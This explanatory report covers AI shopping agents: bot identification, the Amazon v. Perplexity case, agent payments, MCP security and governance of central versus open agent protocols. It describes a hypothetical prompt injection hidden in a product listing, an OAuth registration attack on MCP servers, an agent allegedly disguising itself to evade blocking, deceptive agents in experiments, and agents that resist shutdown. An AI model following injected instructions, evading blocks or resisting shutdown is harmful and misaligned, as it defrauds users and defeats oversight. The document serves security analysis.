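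They concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. A company that sells loyal agents today would face the same temptations as any other and might not keep them loyal, and many earlier attempts to decentralize the internet failed. People may also find platform agents more convenient.

Another problem with a ban on blocking agents is that it would help Muse get into Amazon's shop as much as it would help a small company's loyal agent. Regulators would have to judge which agents are loyal or let them all in.

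Kapoor and colleagues also propose clearing houses that would monitor agents' transactions for fraud and collusion. They don't expect these to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. Banking history gives some reason to doubt this. New York's clearing house began by helping banks exchange checks, but it was soon lending to some members during a financial panic and turning others away.

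### How websites recognize agents

The oldest way for a website to limit automated visitors is to publish a file, robots.txt, listing pages they should avoid. EMARKETER points out that the file doesn't block anything, and reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, added similar instructions telling bots not to complete purchases. Amazon also uses software on its servers to detect and reject AI agents.

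Some sites set different rules for different programs run by the same company. By November 2025, Amazon had a rule against the program that collects text to train OpenAI's models. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon then added rules against two other OpenAI programs, including the one that fetches a live page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI's economists estimated that those two programs helped answer about 50 million shopping questions a day.

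To apply such rules, a site has to identify its visitors. Browsers and bots normally send a line of text saying what they are, called the user-agent string, but any program can copy another's. Sites therefore look for other clues, such as unusually fast clicks or a network address in a data centre. These clues work poorly against an agent inside the user's own browser, because the agent shares the user's home connection and may already be logged in.

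A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Engineers at the IETF have been developing a method called Web Bot Auth:

1. The company running the agent publishes a public key at a standard location on its website.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and expires after a short time, so nobody can save it and use it elsewhere.
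3. The shop, or the network that screens its traffic, looks up the public key and checks the signature.

Like the credentials in a registry, the signature proves only who runs the agent. It doesn't show that the tenant approved the purchase, and the shop still has to decide whether to let the agent in.

Many shops will probably let a screening network decide which agents to admit. Cloudflare, which helped develop the signature method, can check agents' signatures for the many websites it serves. A new company can publish a key without anyone's permission, but many sites will be closed to its agents if Cloudflare blocks them by default. Small mail servers have the same problem with Gmail's filters.

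An agent that identifies itself with a signature is also easier to block, so its maker has a commercial reason to identify it only if shops treat identified agents better than disguised ones. This problem was central to the first big lawsuit over shopping agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user, in 2025. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

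Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that would have announced an active agent and let Amazon block it.

Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. It sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse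 Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. It cited Perplexity's statement that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and an earlier case in which a company broke the law by continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon also said the assistant created security risks and might not pick the best price or delivery option.

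Perplexity replied that its servers never contacted Amazon's, because the user's browser fetched each page and Perplexity received only screenshots. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

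A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordering Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold, and three appeals judges cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeals judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which means a person or a company, and the judges considered the assistant a tool. They noted that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers guilty of helping with a federal crime. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Perplexity said Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks.

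Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that websites now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar, which goes further than the ruling. The judges considered only a temporary order, under two laws and on "narrow facts", and said that the answer might differ if Perplexity was found to control the assistant more closely. An agent that contacts shops from its maker's servers would raise a different question. Smith also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

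Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

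### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed that complaint. Customers who sent the agent to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complained that Meta's agent Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

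Security is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but it doesn't explain why Amazon should refuse one that does. A shop may have other good reasons to refuse, such as the cost of handling mistaken orders. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in refusing, since it sells its own agents and earns a great deal from advertisements that an agent may skip. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. The tenant could lose either way, since Meta might steer an agent's choices just as Amazon steers its own search results.

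The appeals court's ruling therefore changed less for shoppers than it seemed to. Amazon lost one legal option against the makers of agents, but it can still block the agents. It also has a contract with the customers who use them, which it could enforce by closing their accounts.

### How x402 attaches a payment to a web request

Once a seller has let an agent in, the agent has to pay. In the 1990s, the web's designers reserved a reply code for this, 402 "Payment Required", but never settled how it should work. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built a payment protocol called x402 around the code.

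Suppose the tenant's agent wants to read a laboratory's safety test of the heater, and access costs 27 cents. The agent might pay in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar.

1. The agent asks the laboratory's server for the test.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the account to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts.
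3. The agent checks the price against its budget. It then signs an authorization to move exactly 27 cents to that account before a set time.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
5. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the agent's balance and submits the payment to a blockchain.
6. The server sends the test, along with a receipt.

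The agent doesn't need an account with the laboratory, and the exchange can take a few seconds. The facilitator can't redirect the money, because the signature fixes the amount and recipient. It can refuse to process the payment, but the laboratory may use a different facilitator or check the payment itself.

x402 isn't limited to stablecoins. Lambert described it to Roberts as a messaging language that can also carry card payments, if both sides agree. Mastercard has used it for a tool that lets small businesses hand their agents a budget. In one demonstration, the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign, and the agent buys the images, music, script and advertising space.

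### How card networks register agents

Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for agents in 2025. The details differ, but a purchase typically works like this:

1. **Registration.** The company running the agent applies to the card network, which checks the company and approves its agent.
2. **Card.** The tenant adds a card and proves to the bank that it is theirs, perhaps with a fingerprint. The network gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that is useless to anyone else.
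3. **Limits.** The tenant approves an instruction, such as one heater for up to $60 this week.
4. **Recognition.** The agent signs its messages to the shop, which can check that the network has approved it. Visa's version builds on Web Bot Auth.
5. **Payment.** The agent pays with the token. The network and the bank can decline a payment that breaks the limits, and otherwise treat it much like any other card payment.

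These limits would stop the agent from spending $600, but not from buying a bad heater for $59. They also restrict the damage if a thief takes over the agent, and they leave a record of what the tenant approved, which helps in a dispute.

Registration makes the card networks gatekeepers for agents as well as for shops. If a network rejects an agent, the agent cannot use the scheme at any shop that accepts the network's cards. The network therefore has more power over the agent than any one shop does, though the agent's maker can apply to a rival network or use another form of payment.

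### Fees, refunds and liability

A common price for online card payments at small American businesses is 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fixed part makes very small purchases impractical.

| Price | Card fee | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $0.27 | $0.31 | 114% |
| $1.87 | $0.35 | 19% |
| $60.00 | $2.04 | 3.4% |

On a blockchain with low fees, a stablecoin payment of any of these amounts can cost well under a cent. But a seller can also cut card fees by letting customers prepay $10 and deducting 27 cents at a time, which works well for customers who return often. Stablecoins have the clearest advantage when an agent makes tiny purchases from many sellers it will never use again.

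Card fees also pay for protection that stablecoins lack.

| | Card payment | Stablecoin payment |
|---|---|---|
| If the heater never arrives | The tenant can dispute the charge, and the bank can take the money back from the shop | The payment is final, so the tenant depends on the shop to refund it |
| If a thief uses the agent to pay | American law limits a credit cardholder's loss to $50, and the bank or shop bears the rest | The tenant usually bears the whole loss |
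| Who can block the payment | The card network and either side's bank | The facilitator or the stablecoin's issuer |

Few people would dispute a 27-cent charge for a report, so they lose little if the payment is final. The right to a refund on the heater is probably worth more than the $2 fee.

It is unclear under either system who is responsible for an agent's honest mistake. If the tenant asks for a heater and the agent orders a hair dryer, the bank may not treat the charge as fraud, because the tenant authorized the agent to shop. The Ninth Circuit described an agent as its user's tool, which might suggest that the tenant is responsible. But the judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, such as claims for harm the assistant causes.

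In the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), who work at universities and blockchain companies, see promise in crypto's low fees and in accounts that need no human owner. They add that supporters have mostly shown that agents can pay with crypto, and still need to measure whether it works better than centralized alternatives.

### Who governs x402?

Coinbase has handed x402 to a new x402 Foundation, which began formal operations in July 2026 within the Linux Foundation, also home to MCP and A2A. *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026) lists American Express, Mastercard, Visa, Stripe, Google, Amazon Web Services, Shopify and the stablecoin issuer Circle among the x402 Foundation's members. Anyone may use the protocol. The foundation intends to review changes to it in public and have maintainers and working groups coordinate them.

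The card networks' membership makes it more likely that x402 will work with ordinary cards. It also gives them influence over a protocol that could otherwise help sellers avoid their fees. They can't easily stop others from using x402 with stablecoins, since the specification is open, but they could influence which features get attention first. Members also have other options. Stripe, for example, has its own Machine Payments Protocol.

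Counts of x402 payments are a poor guide to how much agents buy. Allen and colleagues note that people can create cryptocurrency accounts without identifying themselves, so one person can open two accounts and send the same coin back and forth. If each payment costs a tenth of a cent, a million fake ones cost only $1,000. Genuine payments can mislead too, as in October 2025, when a burst of x402 activity came largely from people rushing to buy a speculative token called PING. The number of independent sellers earning money from x402 would be a better measure, though it is harder to collect.

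Facilitators have economies of scale, especially in checking for stolen or sanctioned funds. Coinbase had an early lead because it ran a facilitator when it launched the protocol. As long as sellers can switch facilitators by changing a few settings, one facilitator's large market share would be concentration rather than centralization.

The stablecoin is harder to replace. x402 payments most often use USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze the coins in any account, whichever facilitator the seller chooses. A seller can accept a different stablecoin, but its issuer will usually have the same power.

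## What is at stake if agents coordinate through central operators or open protocols?

A stablecoin issuer that can freeze a thief's coins can also freeze an honest customer's. Most central controls over AI agents involve a similar trade-off, which is easiest to see when an agent goes wrong.

Suppose a hotel chain's purchasing agent may spend up to $2,000 on an order without approval. At 2 a.m. it reads a product listing in which a thief has hidden instructions, a trick called prompt injection. The agent follows them and starts ordering phones to the thief's address, placing one $1,900 order a minute, each with a different supplier. By about 5:20 a.m., it has placed 200 orders and spent $380,000.

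The figures are invented, but prompt injection attempts are common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded framework, cites a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### One compromised agent on two paths

On the central path, all 200 suppliers sell through one marketplace, which admits agents, relays their orders and takes the payments. On the open path, the agent finds suppliers through several registries, deals with each directly through A2A, and pays in stablecoins.

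| | One marketplace | Open protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | The operator, which can see many orders going to one new address | Perhaps nobody until the hotel's staff arrive, since each supplier sees one ordinary order |
| Who can stop it? | The operator can suspend the agent throughout the marketplace | The hotel can shut the agent down, while a supplier can refuse only its own order |
| How fast? | Within minutes, if the fraud software works | Probably hours |
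| Who else is cut off? | Possibly every customer who uses the same agent software | Usually nobody, unless suppliers start refusing unfamiliar agents |
| Who can appeal? | Suspended customers can appeal to the operator | The hotel has to persuade each supplier that refuses it |
| Who pays? | Whoever the marketplace's terms make responsible | The hotel or the suppliers, depending on their contracts and local law |

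If the marketplace stops the agent after ten orders, the thief gets phones worth at most $19,000. The example favours the central path, though, because every order goes through one operator. If the thief spread the orders over 20 marketplaces, each operator would see only ten of them.

The open path looks better if the hotel pays by card, because the card network and the hotel's bank can see all 200 payments, and either can decline the rest. Central settlement can therefore provide some of the monitoring that open discovery and ordering lack.

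Shutting down the agent may not be enough if the thief has copied its credentials, because every supplier then has to learn that they are no longer valid. Reid and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to broadcast this without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential. They also describe a buyer who cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. That mistake could happen with either a central operator or an open protocol.

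Who pays is the least settled question. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract law still applies, and in most American states, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The suppliers could argue that they shipped the phones in good faith, and the hotel could argue that the orders were the thief's.

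### The case for and against central operators

The marketplace catches the thief because it can compare orders that no single supplier can see together. Reid and colleagues argue that many failures arise from interactions between agents, so the system may fail even when every firm finds its own records in order. For agents that share a platform, they propose combining data from all participants and adding circuit breakers, which slow or pause trading when a suspicious pattern appears. They also propose a cooling-off period before deals become final.

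Stock exchanges and banks already use similar controls. Agents may be harder to restrain because they can learn what a limit is and stay just below it. Reid and colleagues therefore want operators to keep some triggers secret.

A central operator can also get a security change adopted. In October 2015, the American card networks made most shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit-card fraud, which gave shops a strong reason to buy the readers. A marketplace could go further and refuse orders from any agent whose maker hadn't installed an urgent fix. Bucknall and colleagues, who criticize MCP's concentrated leadership, accept that this concentration might help security for the same reason.

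An operator can set terms in advance for who bears a loss, and it may already hold the money and records needed to apply those terms. This is clearer than a dispute with 200 suppliers in several countries, but not necessarily fairer, because the operator writes the terms and can put the loss on whoever has the least bargaining power.

Fast suspension also harms innocent people. Suppose a marketplace serves ten million agents and thieves take over 1,000 of them in a month. The marketplace's software catches 95% of those, or 950, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000. More than nine in ten of the suspended agents had not been taken over. The operator could require more evidence before suspending an agent, but that would give thieves more time. It can also restore innocent customers quickly, but appeals cost money, and customers with nowhere else to go can't punish an operator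 that neglects them.

The monitoring that catches the thief also shows the operator what the hotel buys, from whom and at what price. An operator that sells its own goods could use this information against the suppliers. The operator could also raise its fees once buyers and sellers depend on it, as Verisign has done with .com names.

A central store of credentials also attracts attackers. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that a breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of the access tokens that agents use to log in. Ruan treats the breach as a symptom of missing institutions, but it also shows how much one company's mistake can expose when it holds everyone's tokens.

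Governments can also pressure the operator, as they did when they had SWIFT cut off Iranian and Russian banks. A marketplace that handled discovery, orders and payments could be more selective, blocking a single buyer, product or seller, and the people affected might not find out why.

### The case for and against open protocols

A new supplier on the open path can publish its catalog and start taking orders without anyone's approval. The hotel can replace its agent, registry or payment service without changing the others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-OSI* that an agent should keep its identity through such a change, so that its owner doesn't depend on a name that a platform issued and can take away. In their design, suppliers sign their own catalog entries, so a dishonest registry "can omit but not forge entries". If the hotel thinks to search a second registry, it can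 find an omitted supplier.

Xu and colleagues built a small prototype in which one agent pays another to generate an image. Settling the payment took less time than generating the image. Keeping the negotiation and delivery off the blockchain cut the cost of settlement by about 51%, compared with a version that recorded more of the exchange on it. These results apply when both agents cooperate, and Xu and colleagues list disputes among the barriers to adoption. Someone would have to set deadlines, decide what counts as evidence and arbitrate. An arbitrator would have power over both agents, though different pairs of agents could choose different arbitrators.

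Failures should also stay more local. If one supplier's server breaks down, the other 199 can still sell. But open protocols don't guarantee this, because agents with different owners may rely on the same tool or language model. Reid and colleagues describe how a malicious update to a popular tool could feed instructions to agents at dozens of organizations that have never dealt with each other.

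Something similar has happened to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its community registry offers skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities. Ruan reports an attack on the registry involving 1,184 malicious skills. The registry had published more than 10,700 skills in all. Anyone could add a skill, but many users relied on this one registry to find them.

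Rules are harder to enforce with open protocols because nobody can expel a cheat from every service at once, and the cheat may return under another name. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. A person with 88 agents can have 87 of them write favorable reviews of the other. Moltbook is a single website, however, so having a central operator doesn't solve this problem unless the operator checks who its members are.

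Responsibility is also harder to establish. The listing's author, the maker of the agent, the hotel and the suppliers may each hold part of the record, and the parts may not fit together. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign a log of what its own agents did. This would make it harder for a firm to change its account later, but a signed log could still be false.

In the extreme case, nobody is left to hold responsible. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could produce agents that nobody can stop. An agent that held its own money and rented its own computers might keep running after its owner wanted it shut down.

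### How secure is MCP in practice?

MCP is the best available evidence on how an open agent protocol handles security. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.6% of the servers it tested had a flaw in the way programs register themselves.

The flaw concerns OAuth, a method that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The program's maker normally registers it with the service in advance and supplies a return address. When a user approves the program, the service sends a one-time code to that address, and the program exchanges the code for access. Registering every program by hand is impractical when thousands of different agents may want to connect, so MCP allowed dynamic client registration, in which the program registers itself.

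Many servers accept registrations without checking them properly, which makes an attack like this possible:

1. The attacker registers a program under an innocent name, with a return address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real service's login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the program.
4. The service sends the code to the attacker, who uses it to enter the victim's account.

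The attacker still has to trick somebody into approving the program. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the flaws but didn't use them to access real users' data.

The 96.6% figure refers to 115 of the 119 servers tested. All 119 had at least one flaw of some kind. Zhou and colleagues started with 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised automatic registration. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict corporate access controls. Those servers may well have been better protected, so the result shouldn't be applied to MCP servers in general.

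Of all 7,973, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and phone numbers.

Other counts vary widely because they measure different things. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. He found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, though some may have used another form of login. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites two earlier studies with much lower figures. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and the other identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or about 1.2%. Researchers who read code or registry entries can't see how an owner has set up a running server, which may explain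 part of the gap.

Fewer flaws have been publicly catalogued. As of February, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) had confirmed that 24 of the 119 public vulnerability records it examined concerned MCP. Most of those 24 were rated critical or high.

Security fixes spread slowly even when engineers know what to do. In MCP's November 2025 version, the preferred way to register a program is to identify it by a web address where its maker publishes its details. A server can then check the return address against that page. Unknown programs can still connect this way, so MCP can stay open without the original flaw. But the new version kept the old method as a fallback so that existing programs would still work. Bucknall and colleagues expect the drawbacks of such compromises to grow as MCP does. Encryption and other security measures spread slowly across the internet for similar reasons.

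In April 2026, the company OX Security pointed out that when an agent starts an MCP server on the user's computer, MCP's official software kits pass the launch command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the agent's settings can therefore make it run any program. One proposed fix would have let agents launch only verified servers, but according to Bucknall and colleagues, it would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, so the makers of each AI application are responsible for protecting them.

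A small group can change MCP's rules, but it can't update other people's servers, so centralized rule-setting doesn't bring the quick fixes that a central operator can make. It also doesn't protect users from a server that changes after they have come to trust it. For example, the maker of an unofficial server for the email service Postmark released 15 versions before adding code that secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside address.

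Finding somebody to fix a faulty server can be difficult. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. Some owners may have repaired or moved their servers, but many were probably running short-lived experiments.

### What researchers have tested and what they propose

Several experiments suggest that agents can behave reasonably one by one and badly together. Reid and colleagues summarize these:

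- Adding one persuasive dishonest agent to a debate among AI agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.
- Language models that shared a simulated fishery or pasture usually depleted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.
- In a version of the party game Werewolf, AI agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, though competent human players win about equally often on each side.

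Evidence from real markets supports this. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the programs could not communicate directly. That software was much simpler than today's agents. This research shows why agents need some coordination, but none of it compares a central operator with an open protocol, so it doesn't show which would provide that coordination better.

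Most of the other work offers classifications and proposals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, come into conflict, or collude against everyone else. The hotel's agent fits none of these neatly. It belongs more to multi-agent security, one of seven risk factors the paper examines, which also include network effects and unequal information.

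A central operator can help agents that want to cooperate, and it may detect collusion by comparing prices. But an operator that earns a percentage of each sale gains from higher prices, so it may have little reason to look for collusion.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools that would work outside the agents. Identity binding would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link could stay confidential unless, for example, a court needed it. Separate channels for agents would let a supplier stop automated orders during an attack while people continued to shop. Rollbacks would undo an agent's actions where possible.

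Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposals. Agents that don't identify themselves could still use the channels meant for people. Sellers may resist rollbacks because rollbacks make demand less predictable. Owners may supervise their agents less if someone else fixes the agents' mistakes, though insurance with a deductible would leave owners with part of the loss.

They also propose certifying agents' properties, such as regular human review. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, is a discouraging precedent. It certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them, so its badge was easy to get, and dishonest sites had the most to gain from it. An economist found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others.

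Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ask in *Virtual Agent Economies* how closely agents' markets should connect to the human economy. A sealed market would keep a crash among agents from spreading to people's savings. They expect connected markets to emerge by default, because sealing them off would take an agreement among many parties who each gain by staying connected. Agents in a sealed market also couldn't order real towels for a hotel, so sealed markets suit experiments better than everyday trade.

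Reid and colleagues offer a way to work out who can act. If one organization runs all the agents, it can fix most problems itself. If several organizations share a platform or a contract, some controls move to a shared body. On the open internet, each firm can restrict its own agents and treat unknown ones as hostile, but other controls have no operator. No one issues identities that all agents accept or has the authority to halt a failure that spreads across several registries.

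### Measures that could make either path accountable

**Interoperability and portability duties** mainly affect discovery and live operation, and make it easier to switch providers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, places such duties on very large platforms called gatekeepers. If the European Commission designates a company's operating system or virtual assistant, the company must give rival services free access to the features its own services use. Users of designated services can also take their data elsewhere.

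The act covers ten kinds of service but has no separate category for AI agents. A popular agent would probably have to qualify as a virtual assistant or fall under the rules for another service, such as an operating system. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own Gemini uses. The act can affect agents through the phones they run on, even if the Commission doesn't designate the agents.

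These duties would help the hotel leave a marketplace that had wrongly suspended it, but they wouldn't stop the thief and could even help a compromised agent reach more services. Gatekeepers may restrict access for security reasons, and regulators then have to judge whether the danger is real or an excuse. Companies can also respond to the duties by withholding features, as Apple has done in Europe.

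**Neutral access rules** would require a marketplace or registry to publish its conditions and apply them equally to its own agents and everyone else's. They would affect discovery, live operation and perhaps settlement. Similar rules didn't stop American electric utilities from obstructing rivals, so regulators turned to independent operators. Regulators may have to do the same with agents, because an operator can favour its own agents in ways that are hard to detect, such as responding slightly more slowly to others. The rules would also need an emergency exception that let the operator suspend the hotel's agent and explain later.

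**Charter reform** would change how rules are set. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the foundation for cloud software has a charter committing it to neutrality and a separate board for companies that use the software without selling it. MCP's foundation could adopt both, along with a policy on conflicts of interest and a way to remove leaders. This would make it harder for large AI companies to block a change that helped their competitors. It might not make the protocol safer, because users with a seat on a board could also oppose a fix that broke their existing servers. It would not change a registry's rankings or a card network's refusals.

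**Shared revocation lists** would help most with the hotel's stolen credentials. They address identity and enforcement. Each supplier would check a common list before accepting an order, and making suppliers liable for orders they accept from listed agents would give them a reason to check.

Short-lived credentials are an alternative because they expire on their own. If credentials last a day and the hotel discovers the theft at a random moment, the thief has 12 more hours on average, enough for 720 orders at one a minute. With one-hour credentials, the average falls to 30 orders. But every agent must then renew its credentials 24 times a day, and if the issuer breaks down for more than an hour, all the honest agents stop too. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal doesn't suit long-running agents.

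A list that everyone checks is also a chokepoint, and it can shut out innocent agents, as email blocklists do to small mail servers. Several competing lists would limit the power of each, but a thief could keep dealing with suppliers whose list was out of date. Whoever keeps a list should at least have to give a reason for each entry, remove the entry after a fixed time unless somebody renews it, and let agents appeal to someone else.

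**Incident reporting** supports enforcement and helps rule-makers learn what goes wrong. It is especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, because there may be no company monitoring them. Suppliers would report the hotel's agent, and a pattern might emerge after a few reports. Chan and colleagues note that companies may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and suggest confidential reporting like that used in aviation. AI systems can also write convincing false reports in large numbers, so recipients would need a way to check who sent them.

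Publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. By the time Padilla's study appeared, 19 of the 68 vulnerabilities were public, and the other 49 remained confidential under a 90-day disclosure process.

**Antitrust guidance** would help competitors cooperate on enforcement. Several marketplaces that agree to block the same agent may be stopping a thief or shutting out a rival. Reid and colleagues think operators lack both a forum and the legal cover to act together against a failure that spreads between them. American antitrust authorities set a precedent for clearer rules in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking the law.

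Guidance for agents could similarly allow companies to exchange stolen credentials and signs of an attack, but not prices or customer lists. Rules for joint decisions to exclude somebody would be harder to write, since these decisions can resemble Visa and Mastercard's old ban on issuing rival cards. A regulator could require each company to make its own decision after seeing the shared evidence. This would be slower than an automatic block, but if one company excluded an agent, its owner could still try to persuade the others.
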